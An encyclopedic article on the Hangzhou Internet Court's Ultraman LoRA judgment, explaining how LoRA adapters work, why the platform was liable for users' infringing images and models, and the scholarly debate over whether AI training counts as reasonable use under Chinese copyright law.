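# The Hangzhou Ultraman LoRA case: training data and reasonable use in Chinese copyright law

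## The dispute, the platform and the law

The Hangzhou Ultraman LoRA case is a Chinese copyright dispute about an online platform where users trained image generators to draw Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction superhero. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, held the company behind the platform liable for Ultraman pictures and models that its users had published. The court also wrote in its judgment that using copyrighted works to train generative AI may count as reasonable use (*heli shiyong*), which in Chinese law means use that needs neither the copyright owner's permission nor payment.

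Chinese courts had rarely addressed AI training before this case. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, searched a Chinese legal database for judgments on AI and reasonable use and found sustained reasoning on the issue only in this case.

### The parties and the platform

In the Hangzhou case, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) translates the Chinese name of Shuimu's platform literally as "Tentacle AI". Xinchuanghua holds the exclusive licence from Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese owner of the Ultraman characters, according to *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, a note by the law firm HFG on a separate Ultraman case that Xinchuanghua brought against another platform in Guangzhou.

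Shuimu took open-source image models from third parties, adapted them and ran them as a paid online service. Lou, working from the judgments, describes three ways in which users made Ultraman pictures with it:

- Training a LoRA. A LoRA is a small add-on that makes an image model draw one character or style reliably. The user uploaded Ultraman images, chose a base model (the general image model underneath), adjusted some settings and ran the training. The user could then keep the finished LoRA, publish it or share it by link.
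- Applying a LoRA. The user typed a prompt about Ultraman, picked a base model and laid an Ultraman LoRA over it. The LoRA could be a stranger's.
- Combining images with a prompt. The user uploaded Ultraman images together with written instructions, and the platform returned new pictures in the same style.

Training was the slow part, but one person had to do it only once, and then anyone on the platform could use the result. Visitors could easily find Ultraman pictures and LoRAs, which appeared on the platform's homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to the court's announcement of the case, given in English in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*.

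### How a LoRA works

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining a whole language model for every new task had become too expensive. For GPT-3, their main example, it cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method also works for image models because they contain the same kind of components.

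A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that multiply whatever comes in. Call one of these tables W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA leaves W exactly as it was and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Here x is the input to that part of the network and h is the output. Suppose W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 weights. For a LoRA of rank 8, B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they hold 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. But their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can shift any of W's outputs. The rank of 8 limits how varied the shifts can be. An image model has many such matrices, and whoever trains the LoRA decides which of them get an add-on.

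Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so the model produces the same images as before. Image models of this type, called diffusion models, start with random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture. To train the LoRA, the software adds noise to one of the user's pictures and has the network predict that noise, guided by a text description. It then adjusts A and B slightly to make the next prediction more accurate, leaving W unchanged. The software repeats this over the set of pictures, which can be small.

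The result draws one character consistently because all the uploaded pictures show that character, even though twenty pictures of Ultraman might have twenty different poses and backgrounds. An adjustment that suits one background does little for the next picture, but adjustments that help with the head or the markings on the suit help every time, so they add up. A rank-8 add-on can respond to at most eight independent directions in its input, so it has little capacity for anything else. When a later prompt points in one of those directions, BAx is large and steers the picture towards Ultraman, whatever noise the picture started from.

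In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to work out what an unlabelled LoRA is for. They assume that the subject shared by all the training pictures most strongly affects the directions to which the LoRA responds most. Their tests support this, as prompts that line up with those directions are much more likely to produce coherent pictures that the base model would not have drawn. However, a LoRA also alters related content that its maker did not target.

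Because W stays fixed, a user can save A and B as a separate small file and share it without the base model. Lou compares it to a "small plug-in". People share such files in large numbers; Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 models and add-ons shared on one site, CivitAI. The file contains numbers and no pictures. But Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that each Ultraman LoRA on Shuimu's platform also had a cover picture and samples, and that these were substantially similar to the character.

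### Two exclusive rights, and liability for helping

Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists the separate rights that make up copyright, and a claimant has to say which of them the defendant infringed. The two that matter here are the reproduction right and the network communication right (also translated as the right of information network dissemination). The reproduction right is the exclusive right to make copies of a work, expressly including by digitizing it. The network communication right is the exclusive right to make a work available online so that members of the public can reach it at a time and place of their choosing.

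These rights correspond roughly to two stages of generative AI. At the training stage, somebody collects and copies works and uses them to adjust a model, which involves the reproduction right. At the output stage, the model generates content and somebody publishes or uses it. A picture of Ultraman in a public online gallery falls under the network communication right, whether it was drawn by a person or generated by a model.

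Users did the uploading and publishing on Shuimu's platform. A claimant can try to show that the platform acted jointly with them and so infringed directly, or that it committed contributory infringement, which means helping another person's infringement when one knew or should have known of it. Contributory infringement requires a direct infringer, here the user, and fault by the helper. "Should have known" matters a great deal in practice because few platforms will admit to knowing. The lawyers Song and Wang summarize the Hangzhou holding as being that the operator knew or should have known what its users were doing and took no effective action.

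Fault depends on the platform's duty of care, meaning the steps it must reasonably take to prevent or stop infringement by users. Platforms usually invoke the "safe harbour" rule, which protects a service that only hosts what others upload, provided that it takes no active part in the infringement and removes infringing material once aware of it.

### The claims and the result

Xinchuanghua filed suit on 20 February 2024. Its copyright claim was that making Ultraman pictures and Ultraman LoRAs available to the public on the platform infringed its network communication right. It challenged the use of AI to train the LoRA and generate the pictures as unfair competition, under a different statute. By the court's account, the copyright claim did not rest on the reproduction right, although copying is the most obvious use of a picture in training.

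According to the law firm CMS, Xinchuanghua demanded that Shuimu suspend the service for training and publishing Ultraman-related models, delete all related models, images, materials and data, and block unauthorised use of the character and its keywords across the whole platform. Xinchuanghua also asked for RMB 300,000 to cover its losses and legal costs.

Shuimu answered that it offered a neutral tool and that users supplied every Ultraman image without any guidance from the company. It claimed the safe harbour, citing the intellectual-property disclaimers in its user agreement and its procedure for taking down infringing content. It also argued that people train models for many lawful purposes, so running a training service does not amount to intending to help infringers. It answered the second claim by arguing that a court should not judge the same conduct twice, under both copyright law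 and competition law.

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found Shuimu liable for contributory infringement of the network communication right. It awarded RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200), a tenth of the sum claimed, and did not rule on unfair competition, since copyright law had already given Xinchuanghua a remedy. According to Ma and colleagues, the court ordered Shuimu to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs that users had published, stop offering those LoRAs for publication or use, and take effective measures to prevent further infringement.

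The court refused to order Shuimu to delete all Ultraman material from the platform, including user uploads, because some uses of the character are lawful. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices report that the court gave learning, research and personal enjoyment as examples. Shuimu could therefore keep its training service.

Only Xinchuanghua, which had won on copyright, appealed. It also wanted a finding of unfair competition, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. Song and Wang date the dismissal to 20 December, but CMS, Lou and Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) all give 30 December. Chambers also gives the case number, (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong No 10332.

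The Internet Court publicised the case on 10 February 2025. Some trackers, including Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Internet Court issued a ruling finding artificial intelligence platform liable*, have since mistaken that day for the date of the ruling. The Digital Policy Alert entry also wrongly names Tsuburaya as the plaintiff, probably because the announcement named neither company. China IP Law Update also suggested that Tsuburaya was the plaintiff, but marked this as a guess.

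The failed appeal made the judgment final between the two companies, but the judgment does not bind other courts. China is not a common-law country, as National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) notes, and the nearest thing to a precedent is a case that the Supreme People's Court has designated as "guiding" or "typical". A lower-court ruling may persuade judges elsewhere, but they can decide a similar case differently.

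### Article 24 and the three-step test

Article 24 of the Copyright Law contains the rules on reasonable use. It lists thirteen cases in which a person may use a work without permission or payment. The entries closest to AI training are these:

- use of a published work for personal study, research or appreciation (item 1);
- appropriate quotation in order to introduce or comment on a work, or to illustrate a point (item 2);
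- translation, adaptation or copying in small numbers by teachers or scientific researchers, for classroom teaching or research, without publication (item 6);
- "other circumstances as provided by laws and administrative regulations" (item 13).

The remaining nine cover news reporting, the reprinting of current-affairs articles, public speeches, official duties of state bodies, copies that libraries and museums make for display or preservation, free performances, art in public places, translation into minority languages, and accessible versions for people who cannot read ordinary print. None of the thirteen mentions AI training or data analysis.

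Even when a use is on the list, the user must name the author and the title of the work. The article's opening sentence also requires that the use not affect the normal use of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Courts apply the list and these two conditions in order, as a three-step test.

The wording comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and from the TRIPS agreement of the World Trade Organization. The drafters of those treaties designed the test as a standard for judging a country's legislation, not for judges deciding individual cases. China nevertheless put the last two steps into its domestic rules, as Article 21 of the Regulations for the Implementation of the Copyright Law. The legislature then moved them into Article 24 of the Copyright Law in the revision of 11 November 2020, which took effect on 1 June 2021. *The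 Copyright Limitations of the 2020 Copyright Law of China* (He, 2024) traces this history and uses the term "two-step test", because the law's list of permitted uses already satisfies the first step.

The move was also relevant to an old disagreement among Chinese courts. Some had treated Article 21 as a general clause and used it to allow uses not on the list, including in a case about the Google Books scanning project. Others read it as an extra check on uses already on the list. On He's reading, the 2020 text settles the matter in favour of the extra check. A 2014 draft would have left the list open, but the thirteenth item in the final version allows new exceptions only through laws and administrative regulations, so judges cannot add their own.

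It is less clear how strictly judges must apply the two conditions. A World Trade Organization panel held in 2000 that the steps are cumulative, so failing any one of them rules out the exception. He expects Chinese courts to take account of that ruling but argues that they need not follow it, since Article 24 is a domestic rule that only borrows the treaty's wording. Where courts have applied the conditions without drawing on American doctrine, they have tended either to say very little or to consider only economic effects, asking whether the use replaces the work in the market and what the owner loses.

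Shuimu, for its part, never invoked Article 24. Lou notes that the Hangzhou Internet Court took up reasonable use of its own accord.

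## How the court treated outputs and training differently

The Hangzhou Internet Court divided generative AI into four stages: data input, model training, content generation and content use. On Shuimu's platform, a user uploaded Ultraman pictures, the software trained a LoRA on them, someone typed a prompt to generate a new picture, and someone published it.

The court wanted a looser standard of liability for input and training than for generation and use. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026), a briefing by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, quotes the court as favouring a "relatively lenient and inclusive" standard for input and training. According to CMS, the court reasoned that AI cannot develop without huge amounts of training data, which inevitably includes other people's works. The stricter standard for generation and use was meant to protect copyright owners in return. This makes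 some practical sense, because a strict rule about training data could prevent a company from building a model at all, while a strict rule about outputs only limits what people do with it.

### Why Shuimu was liable for what users published

The court first considered whether Shuimu had directly infringed the network communication right. It found no evidence that Shuimu and its users had jointly provided the infringing works. Users supplied the training pictures and decided what to generate and publish, so Shuimu was not a direct infringer.

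The Guangzhou Internet Court had reached the opposite result in February 2024, on different facts. The website in that case returned Ultraman pictures to anyone who typed a simple request, and no user had to upload anything. The court held the operator directly liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation, although the model belonged to a third party. *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training*, a 2025 article on Chinese law, criticises the court for not explaining why offering somebody else's model amounts to copying.

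That left contributory infringement, which requires fault. To decide whether Shuimu was at fault, the court looked at the company's business, how obvious the infringement was, how far it was likely to spread and what Shuimu had done to prevent it. The court did not expect Shuimu to check every training picture and every output in advance. China IP Law Update gives the reasoning in English.

The court expected Shuimu to know more about the content on its service than the developers of an open-source model, who provide a general algorithm, because Shuimu had adapted such models for particular uses and offered them directly to consumers. Shuimu also made money from that content. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, users paid for memberships and points, and the company rewarded them for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends. The court treated this income as a direct economic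 benefit, which in Chinese practice raises a platform's duty of care.

The infringement was also easy to notice, even for Shuimu staff who knew nothing about a LoRA's weights. Ultraman is famous, and the homepage and the LoRAs' covers displayed infringing pictures.

The court's most distinctive argument was that the LoRAs made infringing results easier for Shuimu to identify and stop. Image generators usually give unpredictable results, so a platform can hardly foresee or prevent a particular infringement, but an Ultraman LoRA draws the character reliably. The court also reasoned that Shuimu should have foreseen that infringement would spread, because any user could reuse a published LoRA. By this logic, a platform that offers only a general model, without add-ons for particular characters, probably has a lighter duty.

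Finally, Shuimu had done little before Xinchuanghua sued. Its user agreement stated that it would not review what users uploaded and published, and the evidence did not clearly show that it had a prominent complaints channel. After learning of the lawsuit, it blocked Ultraman content and began checking for intellectual-property problems in the background. The court took this as proof that Shuimu could have acted earlier with the technology available at the time.

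The court concluded that Shuimu should have known about the infringements, so the safe harbour did not protect it.

### What the court wrote about training

The court first considered the purpose of training. It wrote that, in principle, generative AI uses earlier works in training to learn from their ideas, language and style, and to extract rules, structures, patterns and trends that help in making new and different works. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, not its ideas or style, so the court concluded that training does not aim to reproduce what copyright protects.

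The court then noted that training generally keeps the works only temporarily, while the software analyses their structure, and that the public does not see them during training or generation.

From these premises the court concluded that training may count as reasonable use where there is no evidence that:

- the generative AI aims to use the work's original expression;
- it has already affected the normal use of the work; or
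- it unreasonably harms the copyright owner's lawful interests.

The conditions about normal use and unreasonable harm come from Article 24, but the one about original expression does not. The list may also be incomplete, because the Chinese text ends it with *deng*, which can mean "and so on".

The phrase "no evidence" leaves the copyright owner to produce the evidence. Lou observes that the court treated reasonable use as a question of how far copyright extends, which a court can examine by itself, rather than as a defence for Shuimu to prove. This is a considerable burden for the owner, since outsiders can rarely see what a developer trained on. Xinchuanghua had already met the problem in Guangzhou, where it asked the court to have Ultraman material removed from the training data. The court refused for lack of direct evidence that the defendant had trained on it, according to 时 (2026),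 in *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？*, an article in the newspaper Workers' Daily. LoRA training on a platform is easier to prove, because users upload the pictures there and often publish the result under the character's name.

Commentators often drop or change the court's conditions. CMS calls the case the first Chinese judgment that AI training complies with "fair use", although the court wrote only that it may comply. 时 states that training does not aim to reproduce original expression or harm a work's normal use, and so can qualify. This treats points that a copyright owner may disprove as facts about all training. Chambers lists transformative use, a reasonable quantity and no harm to the market, but the court's conditions do not mention quantity, and the court used "transformative" to describe the new works that people make later, not the training.

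Commentators also disagree about which stages the passage covers. Lou reads it as saying that generating content may also be reasonable use, and Hogan Lovells applies it to AI-generated images. The court did mention generation when it wrote that the public does not see the earlier works, but the sentence as a whole is about using works in training, and the court wanted a strict standard for generation. The passage is therefore better read as covering only training.

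### The split deletion order

The court discussed training in the part of the judgment on remedies, after finding Shuimu liable, when it was deciding how much Shuimu had to delete. *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026), a compliance guide by the lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin, quotes this part at length. According to the Han Kun lawyers, Xinchuanghua's broad request extended to training data.

The court ordered the published pictures and LoRAs deleted because a provider of generative AI has to guard against infringement in the final output. The court said the infringing LoRAs contained the character's original design features.

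The court refused to order the deletion of everything else, calling for a "prudent and tolerant" attitude to generative AI. Here it set out its view of training, then gave two further reasons for refusing. One was users' lawful private use of pictures stored on the platform, and the other was that Xinchuanghua, or someone with its permission, might also be using such pictures there.

The court could probably have refused the request without discussing whether training is reasonable use, because the two further reasons already show that the request was too broad. Ma and colleagues, however, present the refusal as a consequence of the court's view of training.

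The order also limits the practical benefit of a lenient view of training. Shuimu had to delete the infringing LoRAs as well as the pictures, even though a LoRA consists entirely of weights produced by training. So someone who publishes a model may infringe even if the training was lawful.

### Applying the conditions to a LoRA and a base model

The court did not apply its three conditions to any particular model, so we can only infer how they would apply. The results differ a good deal between an Ultraman LoRA and a general base model.

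Someone who trains an Ultraman LoRA normally wants pictures of Ultraman, and the training reinforces the original expression in the character's design. The LoRA's name, cover and sample pictures would be good evidence of the trainer's aim, so this kind of training looks likely to fail the condition about original expression.

It is less clear whose aim counts, because the court referred to the aim of "generative AI" and did not name a person. The user wanted Ultraman, while Shuimu, the platform, offered a training service for any subject. If only the platform's aim matters, even training an Ultraman LoRA might qualify as reasonable use. That would be odd, because the user chooses the pictures and knows what the LoRA is for.

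The conditions about normal use and harm depend more on what happens after training. A LoRA that one person keeps in a private account does little harm to the Ultraman business. Once it is public, other people can use it instead of paying for licensed artwork. But most of that harm comes from publishing the LoRA, and it is hard to say how much comes from the training. The award of RMB 30,000 does not help separate the two, because it covered losses and legal costs together and compensated for infringement of the network communication right.

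Article 24's separate exception for personal use might also cover a fan who trains a LoRA at home and shows the results to nobody, even though the aim is to draw Ultraman.

A general base model fits the court's description of training much better. Its developer trains it on an enormous number of pictures, of which Ultraman makes up at most a tiny share. A copyright owner would struggle to prove that the developer was aiming at the expression in any one work. That could change if the developer had singled out one studio's films or advertised the model's ability to draw particular characters.

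A model may also draw Ultraman even if nobody intended it to. The third-party model behind the Guangzhou website produced the character when given a simple request. Such pictures suggest that a model has learned protected features, but they would not by themselves establish whether the use met the court's condition, which concerns the aim of the use.

The court assumed that training keeps works only temporarily, but this assumption is weaker for a base model. *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* distinguishes "real-time" training, which loads works briefly into a computer's memory, from training on copies that a developer stores on hard drives or in the cloud. A developer that keeps a library of pictures to train its next few models goes beyond the temporary storage the court described.

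Developers may also find it harder to argue that training does not interfere with the normal use of works if copyright owners commonly sell licences for AI training, because unlicensed training could reduce those sales. In May 2026, 22 Chinese publishing and media organisations jointly called for AI developers to obtain permission before using works, and for licensed collections of training material, 时 reports. The Hangzhou court did not consider such a market in the reasoning that Chinese lawyers quote. An owner who could prove lost licence sales would have a better case than Xinchuanghua had, even against the developer of a base model.

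### What the appeal court left undecided

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment but declined to comment on reasonable use. In Lou's translation, its first reason was that copyright law governs whether the unlicensed use of Ultraman works is reasonable use, and Xinchuanghua had appealed only on unfair competition. Its second was that the platform's users, not Shuimu, were using the works.

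The appeal court framed the question more narrowly than the Internet Court had. It referred to what these users did with Ultraman works, whereas the Internet Court had written about generative AI training in general. The appeal court decided neither question, so it did not endorse the Internet Court's view of training when it dismissed the appeal.

The appeal court did rule on unfair competition. Xinchuanghua pointed to 18 pictures and models that bore some resemblance to Ultraman, and the court said that this complaint, too, belonged under copyright law. It also rejected the argument that Shuimu had provided training targeted at Ultraman, because the platform produced such content only when particular users supplied Ultraman material. The measures Shuimu took after the lawsuit had counted against it at first instance, but the appeal court saw them as a sign that the company was not trying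 to gain an improper advantage over competitors.

### How much weight the passage on training can bear

Shuimu did not plead Article 24, so Xinchuanghua did not have to answer that defence. Lou finds a related argument implied in Shuimu's case, that training does not use a work's expression. Even so, this was not a dispute in which both sides brought evidence on each condition of reasonable use.

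The case also did not include the people whose conduct mattered most. Xinchuanghua had not sued the users who supplied the pictures, so they could not explain what they wanted the LoRAs for. Shuimu had built its service on an existing base model, Stable Diffusion, so the court did not have to examine how a developer collects pictures in bulk, where it gets them or how long it keeps them. 蔡 and 邱 similarly argue that the Chinese cases so far all involve material that users put in, and that none settles what happens when a developer trains a model on lawfully obtained works and the model's outputs do not resemble any one of them.

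The passage is thus weak authority for the claim that training a base model is lawful in China, though it has some persuasive value. 叶 and colleagues note that the High People's Court of Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, chose the case as one of its typical intellectual-property cases of 2024. They also quote Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, who told a forum in 2025 that protection should differ between stages. Du favoured access to data during pre-training, when a developer builds a base model, and more attention to owners' rights when people generate and distribute content.

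## Whether the court's view of training fits Chinese copyright law

The Hangzhou Internet Court did not say which item on Article 24's list covers training, at least in the reasoning that Chinese lawyers quote. Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether a court may skip that step. The Supreme People's Court left the question open in its 2026 Opinions, the guidance on AI disputes that it issued on 7 September.

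### The closed list and the 2011 document

蔡 and 邱, who discuss this ruling alongside two other Chinese cases, think that training fails the three-step test at the first step. They consider training on illegally obtained works an infringement in any event, so they apply the test only to developers who have lawful copies but no licence. Training matches none of the specific cases in Article 24, and no law or administrative regulation has added a suitable one under item 13. The developer therefore never reaches the conditions about normal use and unreasonable harm, which are the ones the Hangzhou court relied on.

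Others reach a similar view about training in general. Before the ruling, the legal scholar Li An argued in *机器学习的版权规则* (李, 2023) that no interpretation of the opening sentence or item 13 of Article 24 can bring machine learning within the article. The practitioners' guide *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (Chambers, 2025) considers training, especially the copying it involves, difficult to treat as reasonable use under the current law. 叶 and colleagues warn that loading, analysing and storing works on a server during training is very likely to infringe the reproduction right.

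The usual reply relies on a policy document about intellectual property trials that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2011. Its Article 8 lets a court find reasonable use in special circumstances, where this is truly necessary to promote technological innovation and commercial development. The court is to consider:

- the nature and purpose of the use;
- the nature of the work;
- the quantity and quality of the part used;
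- the effect on the work's potential market or value.

The use must also satisfy the last two steps of the three-step test. The four factors closely resemble those of the American fair use doctrine, which can excuse a use that no statute lists.

In their 2025 article *從技術本位到利益平衡*, the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin concede that the wording of Article 24 hardly yields an exception for training. But they read the 2011 document as allowing courts to weigh the four factors anyway, and point out that Chinese courts have often done so since. 蔡 and 邱 report the opposing view that Article 8 presupposes the existing list of limitations and exceptions, because it tells courts how to apply them "properly". On this view, the four factors can at most help a judge decide whether a use passes the first step.

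Supporters of the broader reading often cite the writer Wang Xin's lawsuit against Google over a scanned book, but the case helps AI developers less than it might seem to. In 2013 the Beijing High People's Court accepted Google's display of short extracts but held that scanning the full text infringed copyright. Training resembles the scanning more than the display of extracts, because a developer also makes full copies that the public does not see.

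The narrower reading looks stronger today. The 2011 document predates the 2020 revision of the Copyright Law, under which only laws and administrative regulations can create new exceptions. A court's policy document is neither. It can still guide judges in applying existing exceptions, but it is hard to see how it could now authorise a new one.

Taken strictly, though, the objection would make unlicensed training by commercial developers unlawful however little harm it caused. 蔡 and 邱 themselves observe that none of the three courts they discuss drew that conclusion. They describe the Hangzhou court as having found reasonable use outside the cases in the statute.

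### Lou's market theory and the American cases

蔡 and 邱 see a gap in the court's reasoning, but Lou sees a sign of how the law is developing. In Lou's reading, the court implicitly applied the three-step test, skipping the fixed categories and evaluating the use directly. The court raised reasonable use on its own initiative, which fits this reading. Lou argues that the limits of reasonable use should shift as the AI industry and the markets for copyrighted works develop, a theory Lou calls "Develop-Fair Use".

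Under this theory, a judge weighs the interests of two industries. AI companies claim reasonable use to develop markets for their products, while publishers and other copyright owners develop their own markets, such as one for training licences, partly to defeat that claim. Whether training is reasonable use depends on the evidence about those markets, so the answer can change over time.

Lou also argues that Article 24 leaves room for the four American factors, matching the condition about normal use with the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and the condition about owners' interests with the fourth, the effect on the market. The first match is loose. According to Li An, the World Trade Organization panel of 2000 understood normal use to include the ways owners exploit a work now and might exploit it later. On that reading, normal use concerns the market, as the fourth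 factor does, and has little to do with the user's purpose.

The theory somewhat overstates what the Hangzhou court did. The court mentioned possible effects on owners, but it did not define a market or compare evidence from the two sides. The theory also does not answer the closed-list objection, because it gives judges a reason to want more flexibility but not the power to add exceptions.

Lou compares the ruling with *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which two federal judges in California decided on 23 and 25 June 2025. Both judges found that training language models on books was fair use. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) notes, however, that the *Bartz* judge held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep pirated books in a central library, and that the *Kadrey* judge expressly confined the ruling to the evidence in that case.

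Lou sees a common method in *Bartz* and the Hangzhou ruling because both courts considered the input of works separately from training. But the American judge did this to examine where the copies came from. The Hangzhou court did not make lawful sourcing one of its conditions, although this may matter a great deal to a developer that collects works in bulk.

*Kadrey* bears more directly on Lou's market theory. The judge suggested that a model could harm authors through "market dilution", by filling the market with competing works even if none copies a particular book. Meta won because the authors had not produced enough evidence of this, as 張 and 王 explain. A Chinese copyright owner could try a similar argument under the Hangzhou court's condition about unreasonable harm. This argument would be useful mainly against the developer of a base model. The owner of Ultraman does not need it against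 an Ultraman LoRA, because the LoRA produces pictures of the character itself.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026). Lou, writing when the settlement was only a proposal, treated its figure of $3,000 per work as a price signal for training licences and called it comparable to the Hangzhou award of RMB 30,000. Neither comparison is convincing. The judge had already held that the training was fair use, and Anthropic's remaining exposure came from the pirated library. The Hangzhou award was not a price for training either, because it concerned what users had published.

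The US Justice Department opposes the dilution theory from *Kadrey* in a statement it filed in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, according to 虎嗅's *釜底抽薪* (2026). The department argues that counting competition from works of the same kind defines harm too broadly, and that market harm should count only where outputs substantially copy the original. Much as the Hangzhou court did, it separates obtaining data, training and output, and it argues that an infringing output does not make the training unlawful. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, counted both dilution and lost licence sales as possible harm in May 2025. American law therefore offers Chinese judges several ways to assess market harm, but no settled rule.

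### Does training use a work's expression?

The closed list matters only if copyright covers training. Some scholars argue that it does not, because training makes only "non-expressive use" of works. They say a model extracts statistical patterns from a novel, rather than reading it for its expression as a person does. 張 and 王 trace the idea to American cases about software code and image thumbnails. Anthropic made the same argument to the Copyright Office, describing its use of works as an analysis of statistical relationships between words and concepts.

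If this is right, a developer needs no exception. The Hangzhou court accepted much of the premise but went on to consider reasonable use. Li An insists that a court should first decide whether a use falls within the owner's exclusive rights, and only then look for an exception.

Li An illustrates the difference with the 1996 negotiations on the World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright treaty. A draft would have treated the temporary copies that a computer makes during browsing as reproductions, with room for exceptions. Denmark and Norway wanted such copies excluded from the reproduction right, and the conference dropped the provision. Chinese law treats temporary copies as outside copyright, according to 張 and 王. On that view, the Hangzhou court's point that training keeps works only temporarily could have made reasonable use unnecessary. Li An doubts that the storage is temporary,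 since machine learning usually involves stable, long-term storage.

A second episode shows why Li An does not exempt all training. Player pianos perform music from holes punched in a paper roll. The US Supreme Court held in 1908 that a roll was not an infringing copy of the score, because only a machine could read it. The Berne Convention gave composers control over such devices in a revision the same year, and Congress changed American law in 1909. Lawmakers had come to accept that people still heard the music, even though nobody read the roll. Li An draws the line for machine learning in a similar place, according to whether a person eventually receives expressive content:

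- A model with no expressive output, such as a face recognition system, uses works in a way that copyright does not control.
- A model that learns common forms of expression from many authors does fall under copyright. The law should exempt this training as reasonable use, unless the owner opts out.
- A model that imitates a particular author needs that author's permission.

Li An would also exempt non-profit research. The second category is a proposal for reform, because Li An does not think the current Article 24 covers it.

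An Ultraman LoRA belongs in the third category, or very close to it. Li An writes about authors rather than characters, but the same reasons apply. The training concentrates on one owner's distinctive expression, and the outputs reproduce it and compete with the original. Permission is also easier to arrange than for a base model, because the trainer has to find only one owner instead of many thousands. This last reason applies more to a platform such as Shuimu than to a fan, who would have little chance of negotiating a licence with Tsuburaya.

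The third category is more controversial when a model imitates only an author's style. Li An treats a consistent personal manner as the core of what copyright protects, whereas the Hangzhou court listed style among the things a model may learn in training. This disagreement does not affect the Ultraman dispute, because the character's design is protected expression.

Supporters of non-expressive use could reply that LoRA training involves the same kind of calculation as any other training. If only the calculation matters, training an Ultraman LoRA also falls outside copyright, and the owner can act only against what people do with the file and the pictures. But it is hard to argue that such training does not retain expression when the Hangzhou court found that the finished LoRAs contained the character's original design features.

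張 and 王 reject the idea of non-expressive use for base models too. They argue that developers seek out well-written books because of how they are written, and that a model's weights may store expression in a form people cannot read. In their view, whether training transforms a work is a matter of degree. If every work in a training set were the same, the weights would simply be a numerical version of that work, while if the works had nothing in common, one could hardly connect the weights with any of them. Real training sets fall between these extremes, and a set of Ultraman pictures is close to the first. Citing this ruling, 張 and 王 say that training a dedicated model on a few pictures of Ultraman can hardly count as transforming their content.

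張 and 王 would have courts look at the model's final purpose and how its operator controls the output. A system that gives doctors diagnostic information seldom competes with the works it was trained on, but one that produces pictures for people to enjoy may. Cleaning the training data to reduce memorisation, or blocking certain keywords, lowers that risk. They also want courts to consider whether the works are factual or imaginative, how good they are, and whether the developer is pretraining a general model or fine-tuning it on a narrow set. In a footnote, they criticise the tendency to treat the AI system itself as the user of works, which also appears in the Hangzhou court's wording.

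Under these factors, a base model has a fair chance of qualifying as reasonable use, even if it generates art, as long as its developer has not targeted particular works and has taken precautions. Nearly all of the factors count against an Ultraman LoRA. Its trainer cannot rely on safeguards either, because a filter that blocked images of Ultraman would make the LoRA useless. A platform could still block such LoRAs, as Shuimu did after the lawsuit, but that would help the platform's case more than the user's.

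This approach makes the legality of training depend on later events. A developer copies works before anyone knows all the ways the model will be used, and another company may deploy it. The Justice Department's argument for judging training separately from output avoids that uncertainty. But it would require a court to ignore the output, which is the clearest evidence of why somebody trained an Ultraman LoRA.

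*论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (李, 2025), by a different scholar, Li Mingxuan, draws a simpler line. The article is about property interests in data and large models generally, not this ruling. Li Mingxuan would allow reasonable use only of public data and only for pretraining, and would let owners opt out by technical means. The reason for the exception is economic, since a developer cannot bargain with the vast number of people who have rights in a pretraining set. An Ultraman LoRA would fall outside the exception, whatever its maker intended, because it involves fine-tuning.

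### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and proposals for a new rule

*人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), an article in a Shandong university journal, contrasts the Hangzhou ruling with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. A federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025, and the appeal court upheld the decision in September 2026, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*.

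The two cases are less opposed than the Shandong article suggests. It presents them as opposite answers on whether training qualifies, and attributes the difference to the two countries' legislation and to how the courts assessed the purpose of the use, the copying and the effect on the market. But the American court had to decide whether Ross infringed by copying headnotes for training. Xinchuanghua did not rely on the reproduction right, so the Hangzhou court could discuss training in general terms without deciding whether anyone had infringed by training a model.

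Ross might well have lost under the Hangzhou court's conditions too, because it was building a rival to the product whose material it copied, which would be good evidence of an effect on normal use. The case also suggests a limit to 張 and 王's example of legal research as a purpose that usually does little harm to the works used in training. That may be true of the novels in a training set, but not of a legal database that the new product competes with.

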